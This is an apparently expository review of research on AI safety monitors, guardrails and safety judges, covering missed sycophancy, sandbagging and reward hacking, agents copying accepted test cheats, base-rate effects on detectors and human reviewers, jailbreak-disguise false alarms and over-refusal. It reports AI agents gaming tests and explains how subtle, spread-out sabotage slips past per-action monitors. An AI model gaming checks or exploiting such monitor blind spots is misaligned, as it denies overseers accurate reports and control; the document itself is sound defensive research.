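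Across 22 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several from the Llama and Qwen families, monitors missed safety violations least often. They missed many cases of sycophancy and bias but raised few false alarms, so they were classifying most examples in these categories as harmless. On specification gaming, the rates of misses and false alarms were moderate on average but varied widely between models. The misbehaviour that the benchmark's designers considered hardest to detect was therefore not the kind monitors missed most often.

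Not every monitor does worse on subtle misbehaviour. Before any extra training, Qwen3-4B missed 59% of the insecure code, which counts as an explicit violation, and 49% of the specification gaming. A small model that has trouble spotting security flaws may miss violations that a benchmark's designers consider explicit.

### Why subtle misbehaviour gives a monitor less to work with

Some examples of misbehaviour contain cues from the way researchers produced them. In the FAR.AI data, some deceptive answers include stage directions such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice. A detector could score well by recognising such acting, but a model that quietly leaves out a fact would not produce it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on other writers' short, plain answers did even worse on unprompted lies.

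Evidence can also be spread over many steps, each of which means little alone. Suppose each of ten actions is twice as likely in a sabotaged session as in an honest one, and the actions are independent. At a base rate of 1%, seeing one of them raises the probability of sabotage to only 2%. Seeing all ten multiplies the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to 91%. A monitor that judges each action separately would flag nothing, even though the actions together make sabotage likely.

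*AutoMonitor-Bench* found signs of this problem when it asked monitors to quote the evidence for each accusation. Quoting helped them catch safety violations, which a single passage often reveals, but false alarms rose sharply. It helped little with sycophancy and bias, probably because the hint influences the whole answer. Selecting excerpts can also lose evidence. When Quan and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano choose the most suspicious passages for Qwen 3.5 Flash to judge, Qwen's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.879. It was 0.958 when Qwen chose the passages itself.

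The hardest problem to overcome is that a subtle act often has an innocent explanation. One agent in MALT gave up on a task after using about half of its token budget, which could be sandbagging or ordinary failure. If honest agents give up on 10% of tasks, seeing an agent give up can multiply the odds of sandbagging by at most 10, however capable the monitor is. To learn more, the monitor needs other evidence, such as the fact that people and other models had completed the same task.

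Researchers often label a case using evidence that the monitor doesn't see. *AutoMonitor-Bench* counts an answer as sycophantic only if the same model answered correctly without a hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. The monitor sees only the second answer, which may look like an honest mistake. Some of its misses are therefore due to missing information that even a better monitor couldn't recover from the same transcript.

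### Do access to reasoning and stronger monitors close the gap?

Reading an agent's reasoning can help a lot when the reasoning mentions the misbehaviour. It nearly doubled the share of hacks caught in Terminal Wrench. METR found it essential for detecting sandbagging but of little use for detecting reward hacking, which is usually visible in the code.

Removing the reasoning had mixed effects in *RH-Detect*. It lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, made no difference to GPT-5 Nano, and raised that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. Long reasoning apparently distracts some monitors more than it helps them. All three did poorly when given the reasoning without the actions, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66.

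The best evidence for reading a model's reasoning comes from Cooney and colleagues. Their fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, and had a balanced accuracy of 82% on trained lies, far above the other three. But the researchers used the reasoning to verify what the model believed, so they kept only lies where the hidden belief was visible there. They acknowledge that this favoured the fourth detector. The result shows that a good judge can usually recognise a lie when the model's reasoning reveals it, but not how often the reasoning does so outside the test.

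Stronger monitors do better on average, but their advantage can shrink on harder cases. On the four easier datasets in *RH-Detect*, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.978 and GPT-5 Nano had 0.805. On the long agent sessions in MALT and TRACE, their scores were 0.878 and 0.871. GPT-5 Nano had the highest accuracy of the six monitors on those sessions, 83%, though it was the weakest overall and wrongly flagged 35% of clean cases across all the datasets. An operator who compared the two only on the easier datasets would greatly overestimate Qwen's advantage on long agent sessions. None of the six monitors was a leading model, so a more capable one might well do better on those sessions.

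Detectors that read a model's internal activity might work better on larger models, which may represent their own dishonesty more clearly. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models. All the lies in that study were prompted, and the paper leaves open whether the trend holds for trained lies. FAR.AI's comparison of two models suggests that it might not hold for unprompted lies. The pooled AUROC was higher on the larger model, but the probe flagged a smaller share of the unprompted lies. Two models can't establish a trend, but they show that the overall score can improve while detection of the subtle cases gets worse.

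Detectors can also be trained on subtler examples, and Luikham's results are encouraging because probes trained on spontaneous lies also worked on instructed ones. Attempts to retrain language models as monitors have been less successful. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-4B in *AutoMonitor-Bench* missed none of it and raised only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on sycophancy and bias, it caught nearly everything but also flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. Even after training on all three, it missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

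## What goes wrong when unsafe behaviour is no longer rare?

If a monitor scores each transcript separately and unsafe cases look the same as before, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the effect of unsafe cases becoming more common. But some detectors judge each transcript by comparing it with others, and the people who review alarms have limited time and standards that can drift. Both can make more mistakes simply because unsafe behaviour is common.

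### Detectors that look for the odd one out

Contrast-based detectors compare cases with one another and flag those that differ from the majority. This is useful when nobody knows what form misbehaviour will take, but it relies on most cases being safe.

A simple version gives each transcript a number, such as how many test files the agent edited, and flags any transcript more than three standard deviations from the average. Suppose that honest transcripts all score 0, cheating ones all score d, and a share π of transcripts are cheating. The average is then πd and the standard deviation is d√(π(1 − π)), so the distance of a cheating transcript from the average, in standard deviations, is:

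(d − πd) / [d√(π(1 − π))] = √[(1 − π)/π]

Suppose every honest transcript gets one score, every cheating transcript gets another, and a rule flags any transcript more than three standard deviations from the average. When 1% of transcripts are cheating, each of them is 9.9 standard deviations from the average and easy to flag. At 5% the distance is 4.4, and at 10% it is exactly 3, so the rule stops flagging cheating. Above 90%, the rule flags the honest transcripts instead, because they are now more than three standard deviations from the average. These distances are the same however extreme the cheating is. Real scores vary within each group, so the change would be less abrupt. Using Bayes' rule to adjust for how common cheating is can't correct the problem, because the true-positive rate itself has fallen.

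A language model that compares transcripts should be less fragile, because it has general knowledge of what cheating looks like. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with the TRACE benchmark. It has 517 coding-agent transcripts, of which 249 are benign and 268 contain reward hacks of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth. The detectors, which were the leading models of January 2026, read transcripts singly or in groups of five or ten. The researchers set the benign share of a group to 25%, 50% or 90%.

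The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks, and it improved the most when given ten transcripts at once.

The researchers also measured how well models described the type of hack they found (the "Match Rate"). It was between 0.6 and 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as rewriting a test, but between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that a reader can recognise only by understanding the task's intent, such as padding code to look well documented. Models often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work. Some of the low scores may be due to doubtful labels, since the engineers rejected more of the generated examples in the more subjective categories.

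For every model, the Match Rate rose as the safe share of a group went from 25% to 90%. This is what one would expect if the models use the safe transcripts as a reference. But both of TRACE's measures are F1 scores, and these can change with the base rate even if a detector's error rates don't. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

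The Detection Rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked transcripts and one for benign ones. A detector that caught 10% of hacks and raised no false alarms would have a Detection Rate of 30% if a quarter of the transcripts were benign, 44% if half were, and 57% if 90% were. If the share of benign transcripts differed between GPT-5.2's single and grouped transcripts, some of its 18-point gain could come from that difference rather than from better detection.

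This arithmetic probably explains little of the rise in the Match Rate, because the Match Rate covers only hacks the model has already detected and so excludes benign transcripts. Selection could explain more. If models flag only the most blatant hacks when a group is mostly safe, and those hacks are also the easiest to describe, the Match Rate will rise even if the models are no better at recognising any particular hack. True-positive and false-positive rates for each safe share would settle the question.

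The prompt's instruction to look for "outliers" may also have contributed. A model that took this literally would be reluctant to flag seven transcripts out of ten. TRACE is therefore suggestive evidence that language models lose accuracy when most transcripts in a group show cheating, and a different prompt might reduce the loss. The problem matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at the same task. Once the model has learned a hack, most attempts in a group may use it, and a detector that compares attempts will have few honest ones for reference.

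### How quickly cheating can become common

The base rate of unsafe behaviour can also jump within a single deployment, without any change to the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

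The agents working alone all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the cheats:

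| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

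In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. The base rate of cheating could therefore keep rising even if a monitor had an excellent true-positive rate.

Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of other agents cheating was 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The experiments also favoured cheating because agents had no honest way to pass the tests. They show that the base rate can rise fast, but they don't measure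 how often this happens in ordinary work.

After such a jump, a transcript could no longer be presumed safe just because a monitor didn't flag it. The earlier hypothetical monitor catches 90% of unsafe transcripts and flags 1% of safe ones. If the base rate of unsafe transcripts rose from 7% to 94%, the unsafe share of the transcripts it doesn't flag would rise from less than 1% to 61%.

Copying also makes a monitor's mistakes come in clusters. Suppose a monitor reliably recognises nine out of ten kinds of cheat and never recognises the tenth. If 200 agents each cheat in an unrelated way, it will miss about 20 of them. If all 200 use the same kind of cheat, it will probably catch every one, but it has a one-in-ten chance of missing them all. Testing the monitor on a validation set of unrelated cheats gives the right average miss rate but doesn't reveal the risk of missing all 200 at once.

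### A review queue that overflows

Higher precision doesn't help if reviewers can't get through all the alarms. Suppose the same monitor screens 100,000 transcripts a day, each alarm takes ten minutes to review, and the company employs just enough reviewers to handle the alarms when 0.1% of transcripts are unsafe. Then a new way of cheating spreads and 20% of transcripts become unsafe, while the monitor's error rates stay the same.

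| | 0.1% unsafe | 20% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transcripts | 100 | 20,000 |
| Alarms | 1,089 | 18,800 |
| Precision | 8% | 96% |
| Reviewers needed | 23 | 392 |
| Unsafe transcripts that 23 reviewers read | 90 | about 1,060 |
| Unsafe transcripts that nobody reads | 10 | about 18,940 |

The 23 reviewers can read 1,104 alarms a day, which used to cover every alarm but now covers 6% of them. The monitor still flags 90% of unsafe transcripts, but the share of unsafe transcripts that a person reads has fallen from 90% to about 5%.

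The company could respond by acting on alarms without reading them first, for example by pausing every flagged session. This would have been unreasonable when 92% of alarms were false. It is much easier to defend when only 4% are false, though it would still interrupt 800 safe sessions a day.

Before doing so, the company should check that the extra alarms are real. The false-positive rate could instead have risen to about 19%, perhaps because users had started sending a new kind of harmless request, and that would also produce 18,800 alarms. Reading 50 randomly chosen alarms would show which had happened, since about 48 would be real if unsafe behaviour had become more common and probably none would be if the false-positive rate had risen.

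### How reviewers' standards shift

Decades of experiments suggest that how well reviewers judge a transcript depends on what share of the transcripts are unsafe, which the table treats as making no difference. People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually trace it to *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner.

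Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer, with no other change, has raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Searchers can still distinguish targets from other objects about as well as before, but they require more evidence before reporting one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. This higher threshold is partly sensible, because the threshold that minimises the expected harm from errors also rises when targets are rare.

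Professionals also have high miss rates. According to the trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 known cancers and 50 normal cases into a screening service's everyday work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

If the effect carries over to transcripts, reviewers should miss fewer violations once violations are common, but they may still miss the unusual ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, reviewers who see the same common cheat all day could easily overlook a different and more serious violation.

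Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. In one study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals like those they had approved earlier, so their idea of "unethical" widened as unethical proposals became scarce. In similar studies, students who judged whether dots were blue or purple showed the same kind of shift, even when the researchers warned them or offered a bonus for consistency.

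Only one of the seven studies tested what happens when a category becomes more common. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the students began to reject some dots they had earlier called blue. By analogy, reviewers who see blatant sabotage more often might start to pass borderline cases they used to report. The study had 22 participants and used coloured dots, so it is weak evidence about how people judge long transcripts.

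Feedback seems to determine which way the threshold moves. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people became more reluctant to report a rare category when they learned after each answer whether it was right, and readier to report it when they didn't. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, Caruso and colleagues describe a weaker pattern, in which removing feedback eliminated the reluctance but did not reliably make people readier to report.

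People who review AI transcripts rarely get feedback on every decision. As *When experience does not promote expertise* points out about identity checks, nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Without that feedback, reviewers' thresholds may stay fairly stable or move in the direction that Levari and colleagues found.

The share of violations among the cases reviewers see is the monitor's precision, which rises from 8% to 96% in the queue example. This is a much larger change than in most of these experiments. It could lead reviewers to expect a violation and confirm false alarms without much thought, or to compare each case with the blatant ones around it and dismiss real but milder violations. An operator can find out which mistake reviewers are making by adding transcripts with known labels to the queue.

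Habits formed when violations were rare may also persist for a while. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had just completed a block of rare targets with feedback were more reluctant to report a target in the next block. A team that has spent months on a queue of mostly false alarms may therefore miss more violations than usual when an outbreak begins. A brief refresher might help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms.

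### When a change in base rate does little harm

Some changes in the base rate cause no serious trouble. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested several classifiers on five public datasets, including one of hateful and offensive posts. They resampled the test sets so that only the frequency of each class changed. They mainly measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

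Moderate shifts raised the average calibration error of most classifiers by less than 1.5 percentage points. The researchers had also set a threshold to accept the 80% of predictions in which a classifier was most confident, and it remained nearly as reliable. For Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option, the share of accepted predictions that were wrong rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. Stronger shifts increased calibration error more, by 2.5 points for Jev on hate speech and by 4.8 points for another model on financial news.

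On hate speech, Jev had a much larger calibration error, 28 points, even before any shift. Under moderate shift, correcting for the new class frequencies without labels reduced the error only from 27 points to 25. Also recalibrating on labelled examples reduced it to 7. An operator with some labelled data would therefore gain far more from fixing the monitor's existing calibration than from tracking moderate changes in the base rate.

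The log-odds correction helps to explain why moderate shifts had so little effect. Hate speech made up 31% of that dataset, and a typical moderate shift changed its share by about 23 points. A rise to 54% multiplies the odds by 2.6, which raises a correct probability of 99% to only 99.6% but raises one of 50% to 72%. Such a shift therefore matters much less for a classifier whose probabilities are mostly close to 0% or 100% than for one with many borderline cases. In the queue example, the odds are multiplied by 250, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 93%.

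The averages are small, but results also vary widely between individual shifts. On hate speech, Jev and a fine-tuned classifier lost the same amount of calibration on average over 2,000 simulated shifts, but the difference between them had a standard deviation of 7.4 points. An operator faces one particular shift, which could be much worse than the average. Resampling old examples also can't simulate a change in what the unsafe cases look like.

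## Why do guardrails and safety judges err most near the policy line?

A content policy sorts requests and answers into allowed and forbidden, and most real traffic is far from the line between them. Cases near the line are hard for both people and software to classify. Some are hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a fire investigator's question about accelerants. Others are dual-use, such as a request to explain a software flaw, which could help someone repair it or exploit it. Answers can also be close to the line, as when a model partly complies with a harmful request but adds warnings.

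### Why errors peak at the threshold

Suppose a guardrail gives each prompt a well-calibrated probability of being harmful and blocks any prompt scored above 50%. Blocking a prompt scored at 99% is a mistake 1% of the time, but blocking one scored at 60% is a mistake 40% of the time, as is passing one scored at 40%. The chance of an error is therefore highest at the threshold.

The same argument applies to expected loss when misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best threshold is 4.8%, as in the earlier example. The expected loss from passing a prompt rises with the score up to that threshold, and the expected loss from blocking falls above it, so expected loss is highest at the threshold. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) proves a general version for filters that screen a model's answers. If a higher score never makes blocking less useful or passing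 more useful, the system is least useful at the optimal threshold.

That proof is about the filter's threshold, which can differ from the policy line. A guardrail that has learned to react to the word "bomb" might give a history question a score of 99%. An operator would see high confidence and have no warning that the guardrail was wrong.

An irrelevant change should also flip a verdict most easily when the score is close to the threshold. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests. Five guardrails changed their verdicts on 11% of the requests on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. Verdicts on answers changed in 8% of cases. Most of the changes were from right to wrong, though a guardrail that is usually right has more right verdicts to change. Adding one passage had almost as much effect as adding ten. Most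 of the changed verdicts probably had borderline scores, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Boundary false alarms and ordinary ones

*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two ways of wrongly blocking a safe prompt. In a "boundary" false alarm, the prompt shares its topic or wording with a particular kind of harmful request, as a clinician's question about eating disorders might. In a "baseline" false alarm, the prompt is ordinary and doesn't resemble any harmful request. For example, an early version of the guardrail flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" because its developers had translated only the harmful training examples, so it had learned to treat Chinese script as a sign of harm.

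More varied everyday prompts can correct baseline false alarms, but they do little for boundary false alarms because everyday prompts rarely contain the alarming vocabulary. To correct boundary false alarms, the developers pair each harmful request with one of the harmless mirrors described earlier. In an arson pair, both prompts might mention accelerants and ignition points, but one writer wants to start a fire and the other wants to investigate one. Because the shared words no longer predict the label, the classifier has to learn from the purpose. The developers also add disguises, such as role-play framing or unusual formatting, to both harmful and harmless prompts so that these don't predict the label either.

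They also keep both halves of a pair in the same part of the data. If the harmful half were in the training set and the other half in the test set, a good result could partly reflect familiarity with the topic. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the corpus, 48% are harmless prompts near a boundary, 35% are harmful and 17% are ordinary.

Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These are good results, but they don't separate false alarms near the policy line from baseline false alarms, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed.

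### Easy tests beside harder ones

XSTest, published in 2024, measures false alarms near the policy line with harmless requests that contain risky-looking words. OR-Bench, another benchmark for excessive refusals, followed in 2025. Such tests become less informative once developers train on them. *HaloGuard 1.0* drew on XSTest for its training data, so XSTest is no longer a fresh test of that guardrail.

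Results on easy tests say little about results on harder ones. These are some of the F1 scores that HaloGuard's developers report:

| Guardrail | SimpleSafetyTests | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 98.0 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99.5 | 88.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 99.5 | 88.9 | 68.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B) | 100.0 | 95.9 | 83.5 |

Nine of the ten guardrails in the full comparison had F1 scores of at least 98 on SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are unambiguous. On ToxicChat, where benign and abusive conversation overlap heavily, the same ten scored between 51 and 85. Some of the difference may come from the share of harmful prompts in each benchmark, which also affects F1.

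In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems, including general language models that they prompted to act as guardrails. They deliberately left borderline prompts out of the main test of requests. Qwen3Guard (8B) did best, catching 94.9% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. It can also label a prompt "controversial", which the researchers counted as harmful. It still raised no false alarms on the 300 safe prompts, so those prompts must have been well away from the policy line. The same model's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.9, which an operator who saw only the *BELLS-O* result would not expect.

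### Direct and disguised requests

The predecessor of that benchmark, BELLS, varied how harmful a request was separately from how it was disguised. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, ran it on systems available in early 2025:

| System | Disguised harmful requests caught | Direct harmful requests caught | Ordinary safe requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
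| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4, asked if the prompt is harmful | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

(The paper's main table has the headings of the first two columns the wrong way round, as its results for each type of harm make clear.)

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised harmful requests but almost no direct ones, so it was apparently reacting to the disguise. The team's summary, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some systems flagged any request inside a familiar jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in detecting jailbreaks and are not meant to be general content filters. But a test with only disguised harmful requests and plain safe ones would have made LLM Guard look excellent.

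The newer benchmark measured a median false-alarm rate on disguised harmless requests of 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The median for specialised detectors comes from only five of them, and one of the test sets repeats a single harmless request in many disguises. Waibl and colleagues also made a policy choice when they labelled the disguised requests safe, since an operator who wants to know about users probing the system might prefer to flag them.

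Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the false-positive rate fell from 25.6% to 14.4% while detection stayed at about 77%, which is a real improvement. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the false-positive rate fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, but detection also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. Raising the threshold for flagging an attack could produce the same change.

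General models had trouble with direct requests too when the harm was debatable. In the 2025 test, GPT-4 caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but only 30% of those in the "expert advice" category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 100% and 20%, respectively. Each category had only about 30 prompts. Two human experts had agreed that every prompt was harmful, and the models probably understood the prompts well enough but set a different threshold for harm than the experts did.

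Ordinary traffic is also an easy test. The team's summary cites Anthropic's finding that its constitutional classifiers, guardrails trained on examples generated from written rules, raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. That is a small increase for the average user, but if 1% of traffic were safe requests near the line, the same increase could mean refusing more than a third of them.

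### A coin flip for safety judges

Researchers who test how well models resist attacks use AI judges to decide which answers are harmful. These judges usually agree closely with people when their developers validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four published judges on the answers that matter most in tests of resistance to attacks.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and collected answers from four open models under five published attacks. A separate automatic judge screened the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged, because most of the rest were plain refusals. They rated 6,642 answers on a scale from 1 (a refusal with reasons) to 5 (full compliance). Answers rated 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful.

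By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that answers became rarer as the ratings rose, which fits the counts. A judge that called every answer harmless would be 78% accurate on this set. The researchers therefore took equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, which left 2,746 answers and made chance accuracy 50%.

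The four judges averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Changing the threshold would not have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the poor results to differences between these answers and the ones used in validation. Attacks can distort a model's output, each model has its own style, and some topics are harder to judge. As evidence, the HarmBench judge's accuracy on answers to unmodified requests was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

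The first judge's screening probably matters at least as much, because it removed the easy harmless answers. Suppose a judge catches 70% of harmful answers, never flags a plain refusal, and flags 60% of harmless answers that look harmful. If nine in ten harmless answers are plain refusals, its false-positive rate is 6% and its accuracy on a balanced set is 82%. Without the refusals, the same judge has a false-positive rate of 60% and an accuracy of 55%.

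The coin-flip result therefore applies to answers that another judge has already flagged, and a judge would do much better across all of a model's answers. The definition of harm may also have lowered the judges' accuracy. People counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge whose policy treated such answers as harmless would be marked wrong.

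Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) got a far better result on easier material in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* Their judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human evaluators on 93% to 97% of 300 answers. The models in that study gave unsafe answers only 2% to 28% of the time, and most answers scored at either extreme of the scale. GPT-5.2 is also more capable than the four older judges, so we can't tell from this comparison how well it would do on the harder answers.

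Using several judges did not solve the problem. Their average score had no clear relationship to the human ratings, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. At least three of the four judges were each right on no more than 30% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. In a small trial by the BELLS team, however, a vote among three general models had a detection rate of 94%, compared with 90% for the best single model. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, so it seems less likely to help when a misleading answer fools them all in the same way.

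The researchers also selected the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain may be luck, since they used the same results to choose the requests. Dropping the harder requests also makes the test more lopsided, because a model could behave worst on those.

### What judge errors do to attack success rates

The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the judge flags at least one answer. An attack that collects many answers gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, just as a long session does for a monitor that checks every action. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that collects 100 answers per request and never works could still have a published success rate of 63%.

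*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's reported rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate came last after the correction. To illustrate with invented numbers, an attack with a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 30% falls to 24%, while one with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 70% falls only to 35%.

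This corrects only for false alarms. Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge did not flag, so the true rates could be higher than the corrected ones. The correction is also rough when one request has several flagged answers, because only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, while five have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful answer if the judge's errors are independent. The errors often won't be independent, since the judge may wrongly flag all five answers to the same request for the same reason. It is safer to have a person read a sample of the flagged answers.

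### When annotators disagree

Labels near the policy line are often in doubt. HaloGuard's developers re-examined 1,420 cases in which their guardrail and a benchmark disagreed. They judged 77% of the apparent misses to be harmless prompts wrongly labeled harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of the apparent false alarms had wrong labels. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

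Those examples are persuasive, but the corrected figure is probably too favourable. The developers applied their own policy, which the guardrail had learned to follow, while the benchmark's annotators may have been correctly applying a stricter one. The developers also checked only the cases where the guardrail and the benchmark disagreed. This left out any mistakes the two had in common, so the corrections were almost certain to raise the score.

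Disagreement limits the accuracy that anyone can measure. Suppose two annotators disagree on 30% of cases near the line, each makes mistakes at the same rate e, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

2e(1 − e) = 0.30, which gives e = 0.18

If the benchmark uses one annotator's labels, 18% of them are wrong, and a perfect detector would score only 82%. A detector that is right 90% of the time would score about 76%, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's. The real 10-point gap between the two detectors would shrink to about 6 points. A detector that scored well above 82% would probably have learned to reproduce the annotator's mistakes.

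The problem is easy to miss in a lopsided benchmark. If four in five cases are clear and annotators disagree on only 1% of those, a perfect detector would score about 96% overall.

Taking the majority of three labels would cut the share of wrong labels near the policy line from 18% to 9%, but only if the disagreements are random mistakes. If the annotators read the policy differently, more labels will show which reading is more common, but someone still has to decide what the policy means.

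Label noise is unlikely to explain the near-chance result. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. Even if agreement was lower on the hardest answers, it would have to be very poor to bring a good judge down to 57%.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train the model to give answers that its filter can classify easily, as Ball and Haupt do with Boundary Guidance. The usual approach rewards a model for getting answers past the filter, which can teach it to write answers that fall just short of the threshold. Boundary Guidance instead adds the distance between the filter's score and 0.5 to a score for usefulness. The reward is then higher for an answer that is clearly safe, or so clearly unsafe that the filter will block it.

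Ball and Haupt tried this on four open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average harmfulness, as scored by GPT-4.1, fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Helpfulness rose slightly for two models and did not change significantly for the other two.

Other versions had serious drawbacks. Without the usefulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. With a weaker filter and no usefulness score, the 7-billion-parameter model's overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. A third version rewarded openly harmful answers to harmful requests and relied on the filter to catch them. The filter missed too many, and harmfulness rose for three of the four models.

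The method also moves answers away from the filter's threshold rather than from the policy line. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that if the filter is confidently wrong about some type of harm, training could produce more of it. GPT-4.1 might fail to detect that harm if it made the same error as the filter.

OpenAI's safe completions, introduced in 2025, base the safety decision on the answer rather than the request. According to Ball and Haupt, the training penalises answers that break the policy and rewards helpfulness within it. This suits dual-use requests, because a model can explain how a type of attack works and leave out the operational details without having to determine who is asking. Guardrails can also judge answers instead of requests, which could prevent many false alarms, given the earlier finding that at least 93% of answers were safe even when the prompt was labelled malicious.

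The drawback is that the system has to generate an answer before anyone can judge it, and the hard cases remain. A model that gives careful partial answers will produce more text that falls between an indirect refusal and partial compliance, where the human raters in the coin-flip study had to draw their line.

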